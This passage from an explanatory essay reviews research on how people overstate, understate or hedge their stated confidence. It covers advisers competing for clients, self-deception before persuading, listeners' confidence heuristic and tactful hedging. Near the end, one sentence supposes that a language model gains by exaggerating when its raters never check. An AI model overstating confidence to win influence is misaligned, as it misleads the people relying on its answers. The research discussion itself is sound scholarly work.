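| 2 | 4 black | 3 black | White | −4 + 3 = −1 | 0.30 + 0.3 × (−1.30) = −0.09 |
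| 3 | 3 white | 1 black | White | 3 + 1 = 4 | −0.09 + 0.3 × 4.09 = 1.14 |

The model that fitted the ratings best combines merit with the client's choice:

deviance = bias + b₁ × C + b₂ × M + b₃ × C × M

M is 1 if the adviser's merit is positive and −1 if it is negative. This example assumes that C, the client's choice, is 1 if the client chooses the adviser and 0 if the client ignores her. It uses invented values of 0.6 for the bias, −0.1 for b₁, 0.1 for b₂ and −0.1 for b₃. After the third trial, the adviser's merit is positive. If the client still ignores her, her predicted deviance is 0.6 + 0.1 = 0.7, so on a grid that supports a 3 she would say 3.7 on average. If the client chooses her, her predicted deviance is 0.6 − 0.1 + 0.1 − 0.1 = 0.5. After the second trial, when her merit was slightly negative, her predicted deviance would have been 0.5 whether the client chose her or ignored her.

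The real advisers followed this pattern, overstating their confidence most when they had been doing better than the rival and the client ignored them anyway. The live triads also showed it (p = 0.03 for the interaction), so it was not just a response to the programs. The researchers excluded two other triads because the advisers used only the top two confidence levels. This makes sense for studying changes in confidence, but it removes some of the boldest advisers.

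The link between merit and overstatement may come partly from how the model calculates the value of advice, which is not a proper scoring rule and rewards exaggeration. On a grid that is 75 per cent black, "3 black" has an expected value of 0.75 × 3 − 0.25 × 3 = 1.5, and "5 black" has an expected value of 2.5. An adviser who always exaggerates therefore gains merit over an honest rival even if the two recommend the same urn every time. People will tend to have positive merit during spells of sounding very sure, whether or not they compare themselves with anyone. This would not explain why the client's choice alters the link between merit and overstatement.

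Hertz and colleagues also chose each adviser's γ to fit her ratings, then used it to sort those same ratings into trials with positive and negative merit, which makes a difference between the two groups more likely to appear. The sorted trials showed a clear interaction, but the fitted values of b₂ and b₃ averaged close to zero and varied widely between advisers. The researchers also simulated the simpler models, and none reproduced the pattern. A more convincing check would be to estimate γ from half of each adviser's trials and test for the pattern in the other half.

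### Exaggerating the evidence or misreading it

Researchers who study pairs with visual tasks have to infer what a participant saw, but in this task the screen shows the probability. If an adviser reports a confidence of 3 for a grid when the client is listening and 4 for an identical grid when the client is not, it is reasonable to conclude that she has changed her report and not her private confidence.

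This argument explains the difference between ignored and chosen advisers better than it explains the average overstatement. Nobody can count 100 squares in half a second, and advisers who overestimated the majority colour's share would seem overconfident even if they honestly reported what they saw. They may also have had their own idea of what a 4 meant, since a confidence level is not a percentage. The first three groups always had a rival and a client, so there is no record of how they would have rated the same grids without an audience.

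How much advisers overstate their confidence may depend on the display or the rating scale. In a later version of the game, Zaatri, Aderka and Hertz (2022, *Blend in or stand out*) showed advisers a rack of black and white balls and asked for a rating of one to five stars. The median participant overstated by 0.22 of a star, much less than the 0.67 in the original game, although the two studies also differed in other ways.

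Even the difference between ignored and chosen advisers could have arisen without strategy. To make the client switch advisers, Hertz and colleagues sometimes weakened the evidence one adviser saw, changing a grid with 75 black squares to one with 55. An adviser with weaker evidence is more likely to lose the client, so ignored advisers probably saw weaker grids on average. An adviser who sees a weak grid has more room to overstate than to understate, because they can't go below 1 without recommending the other urn. The model of advice deviance has no term for evidence strength, so it can't separate this effect from a response to the client.

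The client's choice also appears before the grid, whereas Bang and colleagues named the partner only after participants had judged the dots. An adviser who has just been passed over might look at the grid more closely, or with more hope of finding a clear answer, and actually become more confident. To test this, experimenters could ask advisers to bet secretly on the urn in some trials. If advisers bet the same amount on the same grid whether or not the client had chosen them, the extra confidence would be only in what they reported.

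### Paying people to be chosen

Only the online group could earn money by influencing the client, and even their incentive was weak, because the client had to choose them on more than 100 of 130 trials and the weakened grids were meant to stop either adviser from dominating. The laboratory, scanner and live groups earned the same whatever the client did. All four groups nevertheless overstated their confidence most when they were doing well and the client ignored them.

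Zaatri and colleagues recruited 65 people online for a fixed $4 and again found that participants overstated their confidence more when the client ignored them. People evidently compete for a client's attention even without a bonus. This comparison doesn't isolate the effect of payment, though, because the online participants were also older on average, worked at home and did fewer trials than the laboratory and scanner groups.

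Advisers will even give up money to be chosen. In *Self-competence increases the willingness to pay for social influence* (Hertz, Tyropoulou and colleagues, 2020), advisers could give up part of their earnings at the end of each trial to raise their chance of being chosen on the next. The client was a computer program, and being chosen earned them nothing, so they would have kept the most money by never paying. Yet 39 of 49 people online and 38 of 49 in the laboratory paid at least once.

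Online participants paid on 12 per cent of trials and spent only about 12 cents of a possible dollar on average. Laboratory participants paid on 25 per cent and spent about 50 pence of a possible £2. In a control experiment where the same payment only revealed whom the client had chosen, 32 of 50 people never paid, so the option to pay wasn't enough by itself to make most people pay.

Advisers were most likely to pay when they had just been right and the client had ignored them. In another version, they had to decide whether to pay before the coin appeared, and ignored advisers paid more often when the evidence was clear. They seem to have been advertising good advice rather than covering up bad advice. As in the earlier study, advisers stated more confidence when the client ignored them. In the 2020 study, however, how well they were doing affected what they paid but not how confident they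 said they were. The experiments therefore give stronger evidence that being ignored affects stated confidence than that merit does.

The brain scans from the original study fit the idea that attention is a reward in itself. Activity in the ventral striatum, a region that also responds to food and money, rose when the client switched to the participant and fell when the client switched away.

*The single- and dual-brain mechanisms underlying the adviser's confidence expression strategy switching* (Xie, Liu and colleagues, 2023) is the only one of these studies that deliberately varied the incentive. People gave advice both with and without incentives. Some were defensive with incentives and competitive without them, and others did the reverse. How stressful each person found the two conditions partly explained which pattern they showed. If incentives push people in opposite directions, group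 averages could show no effect even though many individuals change what they say.

### Anxious advisers

Zaatri and colleagues asked whether socially anxious people ignore the competition or pursue another aim. In their replication, participants with higher scores on a social anxiety questionnaire changed their confidence less when the client ignored them. The next experiments suggest that these participants were not just reporting what they saw and ignoring everyone else.

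In one experiment, 74 participants gave advice on a series of trials, and on half of them they saw the rival's advice first. The more anxious participants were, the more seeing the rival's advice moved their confidence towards the rival's. In another experiment, the rival was either always very confident or always very hesitant. Participants overall matched the confidence of a confident rival, but only the more anxious ones also lowered theirs to match a hesitant rival.

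Zaatri's less anxious participants showed the same asymmetry as Bang's. But Bang's participants were making a joint decision, while Zaatri's were competing for a client, and sounding like the rival doesn't help an ignored adviser win the client. Anxious advisers may care more about not standing out than about being chosen.

A final experiment divided the rack of balls unequally, so that an adviser might see 20 per cent of it and the rival 80 per cent. Everyone stated less confidence when the rival saw more, and anxious participants lowered theirs further. Some of this drop probably reflects lower private confidence, because a small sample of the balls is a weaker guide to the whole rack. The additional drop among anxious participants could come from excessive self-doubt or from excessive caution in reporting, and we can't tell which from the ratings.

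### Advising people what they already think

The client in these games had no opinion about the urns, so advisers couldn't win favour by agreeing. Real clients often say what they think before they ask for advice. Luo, Zhang and Pan (2025), in *Do we advise as one likes?*, gave advisers the chance to win favour by agreeing with the client. Their set-up is related to the one researchers use to study language models that agree with their users.

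For each property, participants saw a price, advised whether the true price was higher or lower, and recommended a stake from 1 to 60. They judged 66 properties alone, then saw the same properties again, most of them with a client's opinion. They believed the client was the other person taking part, but the researchers had generated the opinions, half of which contradicted the participant's first answer.

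The 73 advisers in the first study moved towards the client's opinion. When the client was wrong about a property, advisers' odds of changing sides were about four times as high if the client disagreed with them as if the client agreed. When the client was right, the odds were nearly ten times as high if the client disagreed. The effect may be larger there because advisers who disagreed with a correct client had been wrong at first and had probably been less sure, so it doesn't have to mean that advisers could recognise a good opinion.

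Those advisers believed that their bonus depended on the client's rating of them, which gave them a reason to agree. In the second study, the 62 advisers' bonus depended on how accurate their advice was, and they still moved towards the client's opinion, though somewhat less. Most students know little about property prices, so they could also have treated the client's opinion as evidence.

Luo and colleagues tested this by having the same advisers go through the properties a third time without seeing any opinions. They told some advisers that they still had the same client and others that they had a new one. Advisers whom the first client had convinced should have given a new client the same advice. But advisers with a new client had about 40 per cent lower odds of keeping an answer they had changed to suit the first client than those with the same client. At least part of the change was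 therefore due to normative influence. Luo and colleagues describe the bias in a summary figure as disappearing with a new client, but their analyses show only that it shrank more than with the old one. The remaining bias could come from informational influence or from advisers remembering their last answer.

The stakes advisers recommended show a similar shift in stated confidence. Cautious clients recommended stakes of about 10 and bold clients about 50, while advisers on their own recommended about 30. On properties where the client's opinion was hidden, advisers in the first study lowered their stakes by 10 points for a cautious client and raised them by 3 for a bold one. If stakes fell by about 3.5 points on the second viewing regardless of the client, each group moved about 7 points towards its client. In the second study, the shift was about half as large. However, stakes reflect willingness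 to take risks as well as confidence, and an adviser might reasonably recommend smaller bets to a cautious person.

Two further studies tested whether advisers learn to agree because clients reward them for it. Clients now accepted or rejected each piece of advice, preferring advice that agreed with their own opinion in one phase and advice that disagreed in another. In the third study, where clients accepted half of the advice overall, 67 of 111 advisers agreed more often in the phase when the client preferred agreement. In the fourth, where clients accepted only 30 per cent, 42 of 100 did, and the effect was not significant.

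Luo and colleagues conclude from a statistical model that advisers learned from feedback in both studies, but gave too much weight to acceptance when they had agreed and too little to rejection. In the fourth study, this conclusion depends almost entirely on the model, and a simpler model that assumed a constant tendency to agree predicted the advice nearly as well. The evidence that advisers lean towards a client's existing view is much stronger than the evidence about how this tendency develops.

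## Overclaiming to persuade, and the cost of being found out

The advisers who overstated their confidence when a client ignored them may have known they were exaggerating, but people can also believe their own exaggerations. The evolutionary biologist Robert Trivers proposed that people deceive themselves because it helps them deceive others. Someone who doubts her own claim may give herself away with a nervous gesture or an unsteady voice. In the formula s = f(p, c), deliberate exaggeration changes f, while self-deception changes p.

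### Confidence before an interview

The economists Peter Schwardmann and Joël van der Weele tested this theory in *Deception and Self-Deception* (2019). In their main experiment, 288 people took a ten-minute intelligence test in anonymous groups of four. The researchers then told half of them, the contestants, that they could earn €15 by convincing "employers" in short face-to-face meetings that they had done well. The other half heard nothing about the meetings. Everyone then privately stated their chance of being in the top two of their group. A follow-up experiment repeated this stage with 400 people.

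| Experiment | Average of those not told | Average of contestants | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main | 57.8% | 62.0% | 4.2 points |
| Follow-up | 54.4% | 60.8% | 6.4 points |

Half of the people in each group are in its top two, so the average answer should be about 50 per cent. Both halves were overconfident, but the prospect of persuading someone increased the excess over 50 per cent by about half in the main experiment and more than doubled it in the follow-up.

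The first result was barely significant (p = 0.049), and was not significant without one person in the control group who gave herself a 5 per cent chance. The follow-up result was stronger (p = 0.006). Combining the two differences, weighted by their precision, gives an effect of about 5 points, with a 95 per cent interval of roughly 2 to 8.

### What a private report can show

The researchers stressed that no other participant would ever see these figures, and they paid for accuracy. If the contestants had given the figures to the employers, the experiment would have shown only that people boast when they gain from it. Each person named a probability s such that she would be equally happy with a lottery that gave her that chance of winning €3 and with receiving €3 if she was in the top two. The computer then drew a probability at random. If it was higher than s, she played the lottery with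 that chance of winning. Otherwise, she received €3 if she was in the top two.

Suppose a contestant privately believes that her chance is 60 per cent but says 65. If the computer draws 63, she has to bet on her test result when she would have preferred the lottery. Honesty is therefore the best policy whatever her attitude to risk. If every probability is equally likely to be drawn, the average cost of a false report is

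€3 × (s − p)² / 2

Exaggerating by five points would cost a contestant less than half a cent, which is hardly a deterrent. The privacy of the report is probably better evidence of sincerity than the payment, because she had nothing to gain by exaggerating to a computer. The simplest explanation is that she had become more confident.

She might still have given a high figure because she was already rehearsing her claim or wanted to look consistent to the researchers. In the follow-up, Schwardmann and van der Weele looked for signs that people wanted to seem consistent, feel less guilty about lying or enjoy the thought of success, and found none. They found some evidence that people expected to benefit from being confident, which fits Trivers's theory better.

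Soldà, Ke and colleagues (2020) also found that people overestimated their performance more when they expected to have to persuade others. When these participants could gather information about how they had done, they searched in a way that made good news more likely. This suggests that people can become more confident without deciding to deceive themselves. For example, someone who has to defend her test result may go back over the puzzles she solved and forget the ones she guessed.

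### Does the added confidence persuade anyone?

Schwardmann and van der Weele wanted to test whether private confidence helps a speaker, so they needed people who had performed equally well but whose confidence differed by chance. They created the difference with unreliable feedback. Before the interviews, the computer drew a coloured ball for each contestant. If she was in the top two, the ball had a 75 per cent chance of being black and a 25 per cent chance of being red. Otherwise, the chances were reversed. A contestant who was 60 per cent sure she was in the top two should move to about 82 per cent after a black ball and 33 per cent after a red one. Contestants then privately reported their confidence again.

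The people who had not known about the meetings now played the employers. Each interviewed four contestants for a few seconds apiece. Contestants said only one sentence, stating that they believed they were in the top two with a probability they chose themselves. Employers then estimated each contestant's chance of being in the top two, and were paid for accuracy. A contestant earned the €15 if a randomly chosen employer ranked her among the best two of the four.

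Employers responded to contestants' confidence but could barely detect their performance. Contestants who drew a black ball received evaluations about 6 points higher than equally good performers who drew a red one (p = 0.02). Each extra point of private confidence raised an evaluation by an estimated third of a point. Among contestants who drew the same colour, being in the top two raised evaluations by only about 4 points, which was not a significant difference.

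At that rate, the 5 points of confidence that contestants gained from expecting to persuade someone would improve their evaluations by less than 2 points. Even this overstates the benefit to contestants as a group, because each employer's four estimates had to add up to 200 per cent. If all four contestants became more confident by the same amount, none of them would gain. The estimate is also based on confidence that people got from a coloured ball, which might sound different from confidence they talked themselves into.

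When the researchers held constant the number that contestants stated, the effect of private confidence on evaluations fell only from 0.32 to 0.29. This suggests that most of the effect was non-verbal, although the researchers describe the verbal and non-verbal routes as about equally important. The split is uncertain because contestants chose their own numbers, and those who chose high ones may have differed in other ways.

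In a third of the sessions, employers first read a three-minute tutorial on spotting liars. These employers gave contestants no credit for private confidence and rated top-two performers about 14 points higher than the rest. The researchers advise against reading much into this apparent defence against overconfidence, because the random draw gave very few contestants in these sessions a ball of the wrong colour, which made it hard to separate confidence from performance.

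### Debaters who come to believe their side

Students who had just taken a test had little experience of selling themselves. Schwardmann, Tripodi and van der Weele (2021), in *Self-Persuasion*, studied 473 people who practise persuasion as a hobby, at four international debating competitions. The debaters learned their topic and side only 15 minutes before each debate. The organisers assigned sides at random, so any later difference in belief between the sides must have come from the assignment.

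Just before the first speech, debaters privately answered three kinds of question. For a motion regretting free movement in the European Union, they estimated the chance that more than 35 per cent of Britons in a 2018 survey saw more disadvantages than advantages in the Schengen Area. They also estimated the chance that supporters of the motion would win most of the other debates on it, so that their own skill didn't affect the answer. Finally, they divided money between a neutral charity and one that campaigned for free movement. After an hour of debate, they answered the same kinds of question again. The table shows how much more supporters of a motion leaned towards it than opponents did.

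| Answer | Gap before the debate | Gap after the debate |
|---|---|---|
| Belief in facts that help the motion | 7.2 points | 5.1 points |
| Chance that its supporters win elsewhere | 5.9 points | 7.9 points |
| Donation, in steps on a nine-step scale | 0.10 (not significant) | 0.20 |

The second row exaggerates the increase, because the researchers repeated that question only at the two online competitions, where the gap before the debate was already 6.9 points. Hearing the other side evidently did little to bring debaters' views closer, although they could list more opposing arguments afterwards than before. At the online competitions, the gap in factual beliefs was still 80 per cent of its post-debate size when the preliminary rounds ended on the second day.

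These gaps are between two groups who argued in opposite directions, so if each side moved equally far from a neutral position, a debater's factual beliefs shifted by about 3.5 points, slightly less than those of the contestants before their interviews. The average effect across the three questions was 0.18 standard deviations, compared with 0.87 in seven earlier laboratory studies. Some of the earlier results are probably inflated. Schwardmann and colleagues know of only one exact replication, of a 1995 bargaining experiment, and it found effects about half as large as the original. The studies of people's confidence in their own test results found smaller effects, of 0.31 standard deviations in Schwardmann and van der Weele's two experiments combined and 0.11 in the work of Soldà and colleagues.

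At the online competitions, the researchers also tested whether a larger prize would make debaters more accurate, offering either €5 or €50. The larger prize made no detectable difference to the gap in factual beliefs. The gap in predictions about other debates was about 5 points with the larger prize and 9 with the smaller one. Higher stakes may have had some effect there, but the difference was not statistically significant.

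Adjudicators, who had no side to defend, answered the same factual and forecasting questions as debaters and had a 69 per cent chance of winning the prize, compared with about 65 per cent for debaters. Schwardmann and colleagues attribute the difference to self-persuasion and put its cost at 19 cents for the small prize and €2 for the large one. This is probably an overestimate, because under their payment rule someone who moves 3.5 points away from a well-calibrated belief loses only about 0.1 of a percentage point in the chance of winning. The larger gap could reflect a few debaters who moved much further than average, but the adjudicators were experts and may have known more.

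Debaters might have changed their minds because they wanted to be convincing, as Trivers's theory implies, or because they had spent 15 minutes collecting arguments for one side. On average, they came up with almost one more argument for their own side than for the other. In the researchers' analysis, this imbalance explained 14 per cent of the gap in factual beliefs and 44 per cent of the gap in predictions about other debates. Collecting one-sided arguments could change debaters' minds even if they had no wish to deceive anyone, as long as they didn't notice that the arguments they had in mind were a biased sample. The interview experiment is better evidence for Trivers because nobody gave the contestants an argument to prepare, although they could have searched their memories in the same one-sided way.

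Believing their own side may help debaters a little. Adjudicators gave slightly higher scores to debaters whose original beliefs happened to fit their assigned side, but the evidence was weak (p just under 0.10). Among debaters with more than the median years of experience, the gap in factual beliefs was less than half as large as among the others, but the gap in predictions was no smaller. If self-persuasion were mainly a skill that wins debates, we might expect it to grow with practice.

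### Why listeners prefer confident speakers

Overclaiming persuades only if listeners take confidence as a sign of knowledge. In *Intuitive evaluation of likelihood judgment producers* (2004), Price and Stone asked students to compare two fictional financial advisers who had estimated the chance that each of several stocks would rise. In all three experiments, students tended to prefer the overconfident adviser to the one who was fairly well calibrated.

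Suppose two advisers expect the same ten stocks to rise, and seven do. The first adviser gave each stock a 70 per cent chance and the second gave each 90. The first described the risk correctly, so a client who uses the figures to decide how much to invest should prefer her. But Price and Stone found that an adviser's confidence made students think she knew more and had been right more often. They call this the confidence heuristic, and like the highest-confidence rule, it rewards exaggeration.

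Groups seem to reward confidence with status as well as agreement. *When overconfidence is revealed to others* summarises research by Anderson and colleagues (2012) in which highly confident people gained higher status whether or not their ability justified their confidence. Anderson and colleagues propose that this is why overconfidence is so common.

A recent replication supports one part of their theory, that people who want status overclaim. Mayiwar and colleagues (2026), in *Desire for status is positively associated with overconfidence*, repeated one of the original studies as a registered report, in which a journal reviews the plan before the researchers know the results. People who cared more about status were more overconfident. The coefficient was 0.19 with the original measure of desire for status and 0.31 with another, according to FORRT's *A status-enhancement account of overconfidence*,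 an entry in an online atlas of replications. The study didn't test whether people who overclaim gain status. The correlation also can't establish which comes first, since people who think highly of themselves may also feel entitled to a high rank.

### When an error comes out

Anderson and colleagues observed the benefits of overconfidence in groups whose members were unlikely to discover each other's real ability. Witnesses in court are more likely to be found out, because a lawyer will look for their mistakes. *Calibration trumps confidence as a basis for witness credibility* (Tenney, MacCoun and colleagues, 2007) reports two experiments in which students judged witnesses. According to The Psychologist, the students at first found a confident witness to a car accident more credible than an unconfident one. After learning that both witnesses had been wrong about what they were doing earlier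 that day, the students found the unconfident one more credible.

Both witnesses had made the same mistake, which had nothing to do with the accident, but they had differed in how sure they were. A listener learns more about a witness from an error if she said she was certain, because it casts doubt on what she means by "certain."

Suppose a colleague thinks there is an 80 per cent chance that the doctor is careful with "certain", and is right 95 per cent of the time when she says it. Otherwise she uses it loosely, and is right 60 per cent of the time. If she says "certain" and turns out to be wrong, the chance that she is careful falls to

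0.8 × 0.05 / (0.8 × 0.05 + 0.2 × 0.4) = 0.33

The colleague's trust in the doctor's next "certain" drops from 88 per cent to 72 per cent. If she had said "probably", he would have learned nothing from the same mistake about whether she is careful or careless, because both kinds of doctor might use that word when they are right 60 per cent of the time.

MacCoun, Spellman and Tenney reached a similar conclusion in two experiments where participants chose between opposing witnesses. Participants believed the witness whose confidence had matched what she knew, and neither confidence nor accuracy alone explained their choices. Listeners therefore appear to use the confidence heuristic by default and abandon it once they can compare a speaker's confidence with her record. Young children don't seem to make this comparison. In *Accuracy, Confidence, and Calibration*, children of five and six considered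 both an informant's confidence and her accuracy, but only adults discredited informants whose confidence was a poor guide to their accuracy.

Self-deception offers little protection when an overclaim is found out. A sincere witness may be more convincing at first, but her sincerity won't help her if listeners ask whether her confidence was justified.

### When overclaiming pays

The two sets of findings are compatible if listeners rarely check what confident people tell them. Let G be the value of the extra influence that a speaker gains by exaggerating, and L the extra damage to her reputation if a listener finds out that the claim was wrong. If she has a probability p of being right, and the listener checks with probability q, then

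expected benefit = G − q(1 − p)L

Exaggerating pays when q is below the break-even point:

q = G / ((1 − p)L)

Suppose exposure costs the doctor ten times as much as she gains from winning the argument at the case conference.

| Chance that the doctor is right | Chance of being caught in an error if checked | Break-even chance of a check |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 20% |
| 70% | 30% | 33% |
| 90% | 10% | 100% |

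When a diagnosis has a 70 per cent chance of being right, she gains on average by exaggerating if her colleagues check fewer than a third of her diagnoses. At 90 per cent, she is wrong so seldom that she never loses by it on average, even if they check every one. If colleagues also admire bold claims that prove correct, they can check more often before she loses by exaggerating. At 70 per cent, an admiration bonus as large as G would raise the break-even checking rate from 33 to 43 per cent.

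The values of G and L depend on the setting. In the interviews, employers evaluated contestants without seeing any test results, so q was zero and a contestant risked nothing by exaggerating. The same is true of a salesman who will never see the customer again, and nearly true of a language model when the person rating its answer doesn't look anything up. Witnesses, and doctors who work with the same colleagues for years, have more to lose. A confident claim may also make a check less likely, since a convinced listener has less reason to look for evidence.

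Self-deception would also distort this calculation. If the doctor has convinced herself that she is 80 per cent likely to be right when the true figure is 70, she will put the break-even rate of checking at 50 per cent instead of 33. If her colleagues check between a third and a half of her diagnoses, she will exaggerate and end up worse off. She may also skip an extra scan that would have revealed her mistake.

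Confidence is harder to check when a speaker conveys it only through manner. Colleagues can compare a stated "95 per cent" with the outcome, but they can't do that with a steady voice. A doctor who says "about 70 per cent" with great assurance may gain influence even though the stated figure is accurate. The contestants' private confidence impressed employers even after the researchers controlled for the number the contestants stated. But the employers gave their verdicts before they learned who had actually done well, so they had no chance to hold a confident manner against anyone.

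## Softening a claim out of modesty, politeness or fear of blame

People sometimes state less confidence than they have when they expect someone to check their claims. They may also soften bad news with a hedge (a cautious word or number, such as "possibly") to spare the listener's feelings. But people also hedge when they are unsure, and the listener can't tell from the word alone whether the speaker is being tactful or is uncertain. In the formula s = f(p, c), a hedge comes from f if it is tactful and from p if the speaker is unsure.

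### Modest claims

Ludwig and Thoma (2012), in *Do Women Have More Shame than Men?*, varied only whether someone else could check a claim. Participants spent seven and a half minutes adding up sets of five two-digit numbers. They then guessed their rank against 21 people who had done the task earlier, and earned €12.50 if the guess was exactly right. An anonymous observer saw two participants' guesses and, in one condition, also learned their true ranks.

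Women and men did equally well at the task. Women guessed significantly worse ranks for themselves when the observer would learn the truth than when the observer would not, while men guessed, if anything, slightly better ones. Women's and men's guesses differed only when the observer would learn the truth.

Ludwig and Thoma also asked everyone whether, if their guess was wrong, their true rank was more likely to be better or worse than the guess, and paid a little for a correct answer. More women said "better" when the observer would learn the truth, which suggests that some of them had lowered the guess they reported but not their private judgement.

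Ludwig and Thoma attribute the low guesses to a fear of shame. Almost 90 per cent of participants said that society disapproves of people who overestimate themselves, and only about 20 per cent said the same of people who underestimate themselves. Women and men agreed on this, but participants expected only men to overestimate their results.

An inflated guess could also cost the observer money, however. The computer picked whichever of the two participants had guessed the better rank, and half of the time that person's true rank determined the observer's pay:

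pay = €0.75 × (22 − true rank)

Suppose one participant is 15th but guesses 5th, and the other is 8th and guesses 9th. The computer picks the first, and the observer gets €5.25 instead of €10.50. An observer who sees the true ranks knows whose guess caused the loss. Some women may have guessed low to avoid that blame, rather than to avoid the shame of misjudging themselves. The observer saw the guesses in both conditions, so the experiment also doesn't show what participants would have guessed without an audience.

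Modesty can depend on the listener too. Heatherington, Burns and Gustafson (1998) tested this in *When Another Stumbles* with 85 first-year college students. The students heard about the academic record of a partner they expected to work with closely, then predicted their own grade average. Some partners were worried about low grades. Women predicted lower grades than men, and the difference was greater when the partner was worried. Hearing about someone's low grades might have made students think the college marked harshly, but this wouldn't obviously affect women more than men. The study had only about 11 students for each combination of the student's gender, the partner's gender and whether the partner was worried.

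Women may also use modesty to protect themselves. Petrova (2026), in *New research suggests women strategically use modesty to avoid backlash*, describes a study in which women expected female peers to judge them harshly for promoting themselves, and were modest to avoid that judgment. Ludwig and Thoma's result is harder to explain this way, because their observers never learned who had made which guess.

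### What "possibly" means before bad news

A patient who hears that she will "possibly" become ill has to judge whether the doctor is unsure or being tactful. If the doctor is being tactful, the risk may be much higher than the word suggests. Bonnefon and Villejoubert (2006), in *Tactful or Doubtful?*, used this ambiguity to explain the severity bias, in which people take the same probability word to mean a higher probability when the illness is worse.

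Researchers asked people in France to imagine their family doctor telling them that they would "possibly" suffer from insomnia soon, and to imagine the same about deafness. About 4 per cent of the population developed each condition in a year. Participants rated how well each figure from 10 to 100 per cent, in steps of ten, matched the probability the doctor had in mind. They then said whether the doctor had used "possibly" because he was unsure or because he wanted to break the news tactfully. The researchers analysed the answers of 810 people, after excluding 131 who thought insomnia was the worse news.

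The table shows the average of the figures that participants thought matched best.

| How participants understood "possibly" | Insomnia | Deafness |
|---|---|---|
| The doctor was unsure | 57% (669 people) | 55% (324 people) |
| The doctor was tactful | 71% (141 people) | 74% (486 people) |
| Everyone | 59% | 67% |

People who thought the doctor was being tactful inferred a probability 14 to 19 points higher than people who thought the doctor was unsure. The severity of the condition hardly changed the estimates within either group, but it raised the share of participants who thought the doctor was being tactful from 17 per cent for insomnia to 60 per cent for deafness. Moving 43 per cent of people from the lower estimate to the higher one raises the average by about 6 to 8 points, roughly the whole severity bias. The 295 people who thought the doctor was unsure in both cases showed no bias,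 with average estimates of 57 per cent for insomnia and 56 per cent for deafness.

Earlier researchers had suggested that a severe illness draws people's attention to higher probabilities. This experiment doesn't fully exclude that, because participants chose their own interpretation of the doctor's words after giving their figures. Someone who had already given deafness a high figure might then have decided that the doctor was being tactful. But if severity raised the figures directly, it should also have raised them among people who thought the doctor was unsure.

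A patient may think her doctor is saying "possibly" to be tactful when the doctor is actually unsure. She may then overestimate the risk of a serious side effect and refuse a treatment that would have helped her.

### Whether speakers really hedge out of tact

Listeners could be wrong about why speakers hedge, but a study of ordinary speech by Youmans (2001), cited by Bonnefon and Villejoubert, gives some evidence of speakers' reasons. American English speakers used 787 probability terms per 20,000 words, and 39 per cent of these were meant to protect someone's feelings or public image rather than to convey a likelihood. That percentage depends on a researcher's judgement of what each speaker meant.

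Sirota and Juanchich (2015), in *A direct and comprehensive test of two postulates of politeness theory*, asked speakers about their own intentions. The 132 American participants imagined that a friend had bought a used car, and that they privately thought it had a 50 per cent chance of breaking down in the next few months. Participants chose one of seven phrases to tell the friend, from "a very small probability" through "evenly probable" to "quite probable". They then said whether they had wanted to communicate the probability they had in mind, to be tactful, or to be cautious in case they were wrong. A second scenario involved a 50 per cent chance that a friend's shares would lose value.

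Participants said they had been tactful or cautious in 110 of the 264 answers (42 per cent). The table combines the two scenarios and leaves out 18 answers that gave some other aim.

| Stated aim | Phrase below 50% | "Evenly probable" | Phrase above 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| To communicate the probability (136 answers) | 10% | 56% | 35% |
| To be tactful (69 answers) | 39% | 29% | 32% |
| To be cautious (41 answers) | 44% | 20% | 37% |

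Tactful and cautious speakers understated the risk about four times as often as the others. The experimenters had set the probability at 50 per cent, so if participants accepted that figure, the groups must have differed in what they reported rather than in what they believed.

The size of the effect is less clear. Participants also said what percentage each phrase meant to them. By that measure, speakers who only wanted to inform conveyed an average of about 57 per cent, tactful speakers about 7 points less and cautious speakers about 12 points less. The tactful speakers' average was therefore closer to the true 50 per cent than the informative speakers' average, partly because the scale offered no middle option except "evenly probable" and partly because tactful speakers used a mixture of high and low phrases.

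People also reported their aim after they had chosen a phrase, and some may have called an odd choice tactful to justify it. An earlier experiment by Juanchich and Sirota (2013), which the later paper summarises, avoids this problem by telling participants which aim to have. Those told to be tactful or cautious conveyed lower probabilities than those told to be informative. But an instruction to be tactful might itself suggest that a lower figure is wanted. The two designs have different weaknesses and gave similar results, so speakers probably do hedge out of tact.

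Listeners may still correct for tact too much. In the French experiment, people who thought the doctor was being tactful added 14 to 19 points, while the Americans who were being tactful had subtracted only about 7. The comparison is rough, because a doctor announcing deafness has more to soften than a friend discussing a car.

### Blame that falls mainly on one kind of error

Caution can raise a forecast as well as lower it. When the forecast was about the friend's car, ten of the 24 cautious speakers understated the risk and ten overstated it. A speaker can be blamed for a needless warning or for a missing one, so the best report depends on which mistake would be worse.

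Suppose a weather forecaster privately believes that rain has a probability p and states s. Under the Brier score, an error costs the same in either direction and honesty is the best policy. But people who get wet may complain more than people who carry an umbrella for nothing. If missed rain costs the forecaster five times as much as a false alarm, then

expected penalty = 5p(1 − s)² + (1 − p)s²

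Raising s slightly reduces the first term at a rate of 10p(1 − s) and increases the second at a rate of 2(1 − p)s. The penalty is lowest when these rates are equal, which gives

s = 5p / (5p + 1 − p)

A forecaster who believes the probability is 10 per cent should therefore state 0.5 / 1.4, or about 36 per cent, which reduces the expected penalty from 0.41 to 0.32. The stated odds are five times the private odds, so 1 to 9 becomes 5 to 9.

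| Private belief | Best report when missed rain costs five times as much |
|---|---|
| 5% | 21% |
| 10% | 36% |
| 20% | 56% |
| 50% | 83% |
| 90% | 98% |

The reports are badly calibrated, but they stay in the same order as the beliefs, so sensitivity doesn't suffer. A listener who knew the penalty could divide the stated odds by five to recover the forecaster's belief. The same formula produces understatement when false alarms are penalised more heavily than missed rain. If the penalty is five times as large, a forecaster who believes the chance of rain is 90 per cent should state only 64.

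### Too much rain in the forecast

Commercial weather forecasts seem to fit this account. Bickel and Kim (2008), in *Verification of The Weather Channel Probability of Precipitation Forecasts*, compared about 169,000 forecasts by The Weather Channel, an American broadcaster, with the actual weather at 42 places over 14 months. When the channel gave a 20 per cent chance of rain for the same day, it rained only 5.5 per cent of the time. Same-day forecasts averaged a 23 per cent chance of rain, but it rained in 18 per cent of cases. On average, the forecasts overstated the chance of rain by almost 9 percentage points from April to September and by 3 points in the cooler months.

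The 4,930 forecasts of 20 per cent account for about four-fifths of the overall same-day bias. Under the formula, forecasters who believed the chance of rain was 5.5 per cent would report 20 per cent if they treated missed rain as about 4.3 times as bad as a false alarm. If they feared missed rain that much in every forecast, the distortion would be largest in the middle of the scale, and rain would have followed a forecast of 50 per cent only about 19 per cent of the time. But Bickel and Kim found that same-day forecasts from 40 to 90 per cent were well calibrated.

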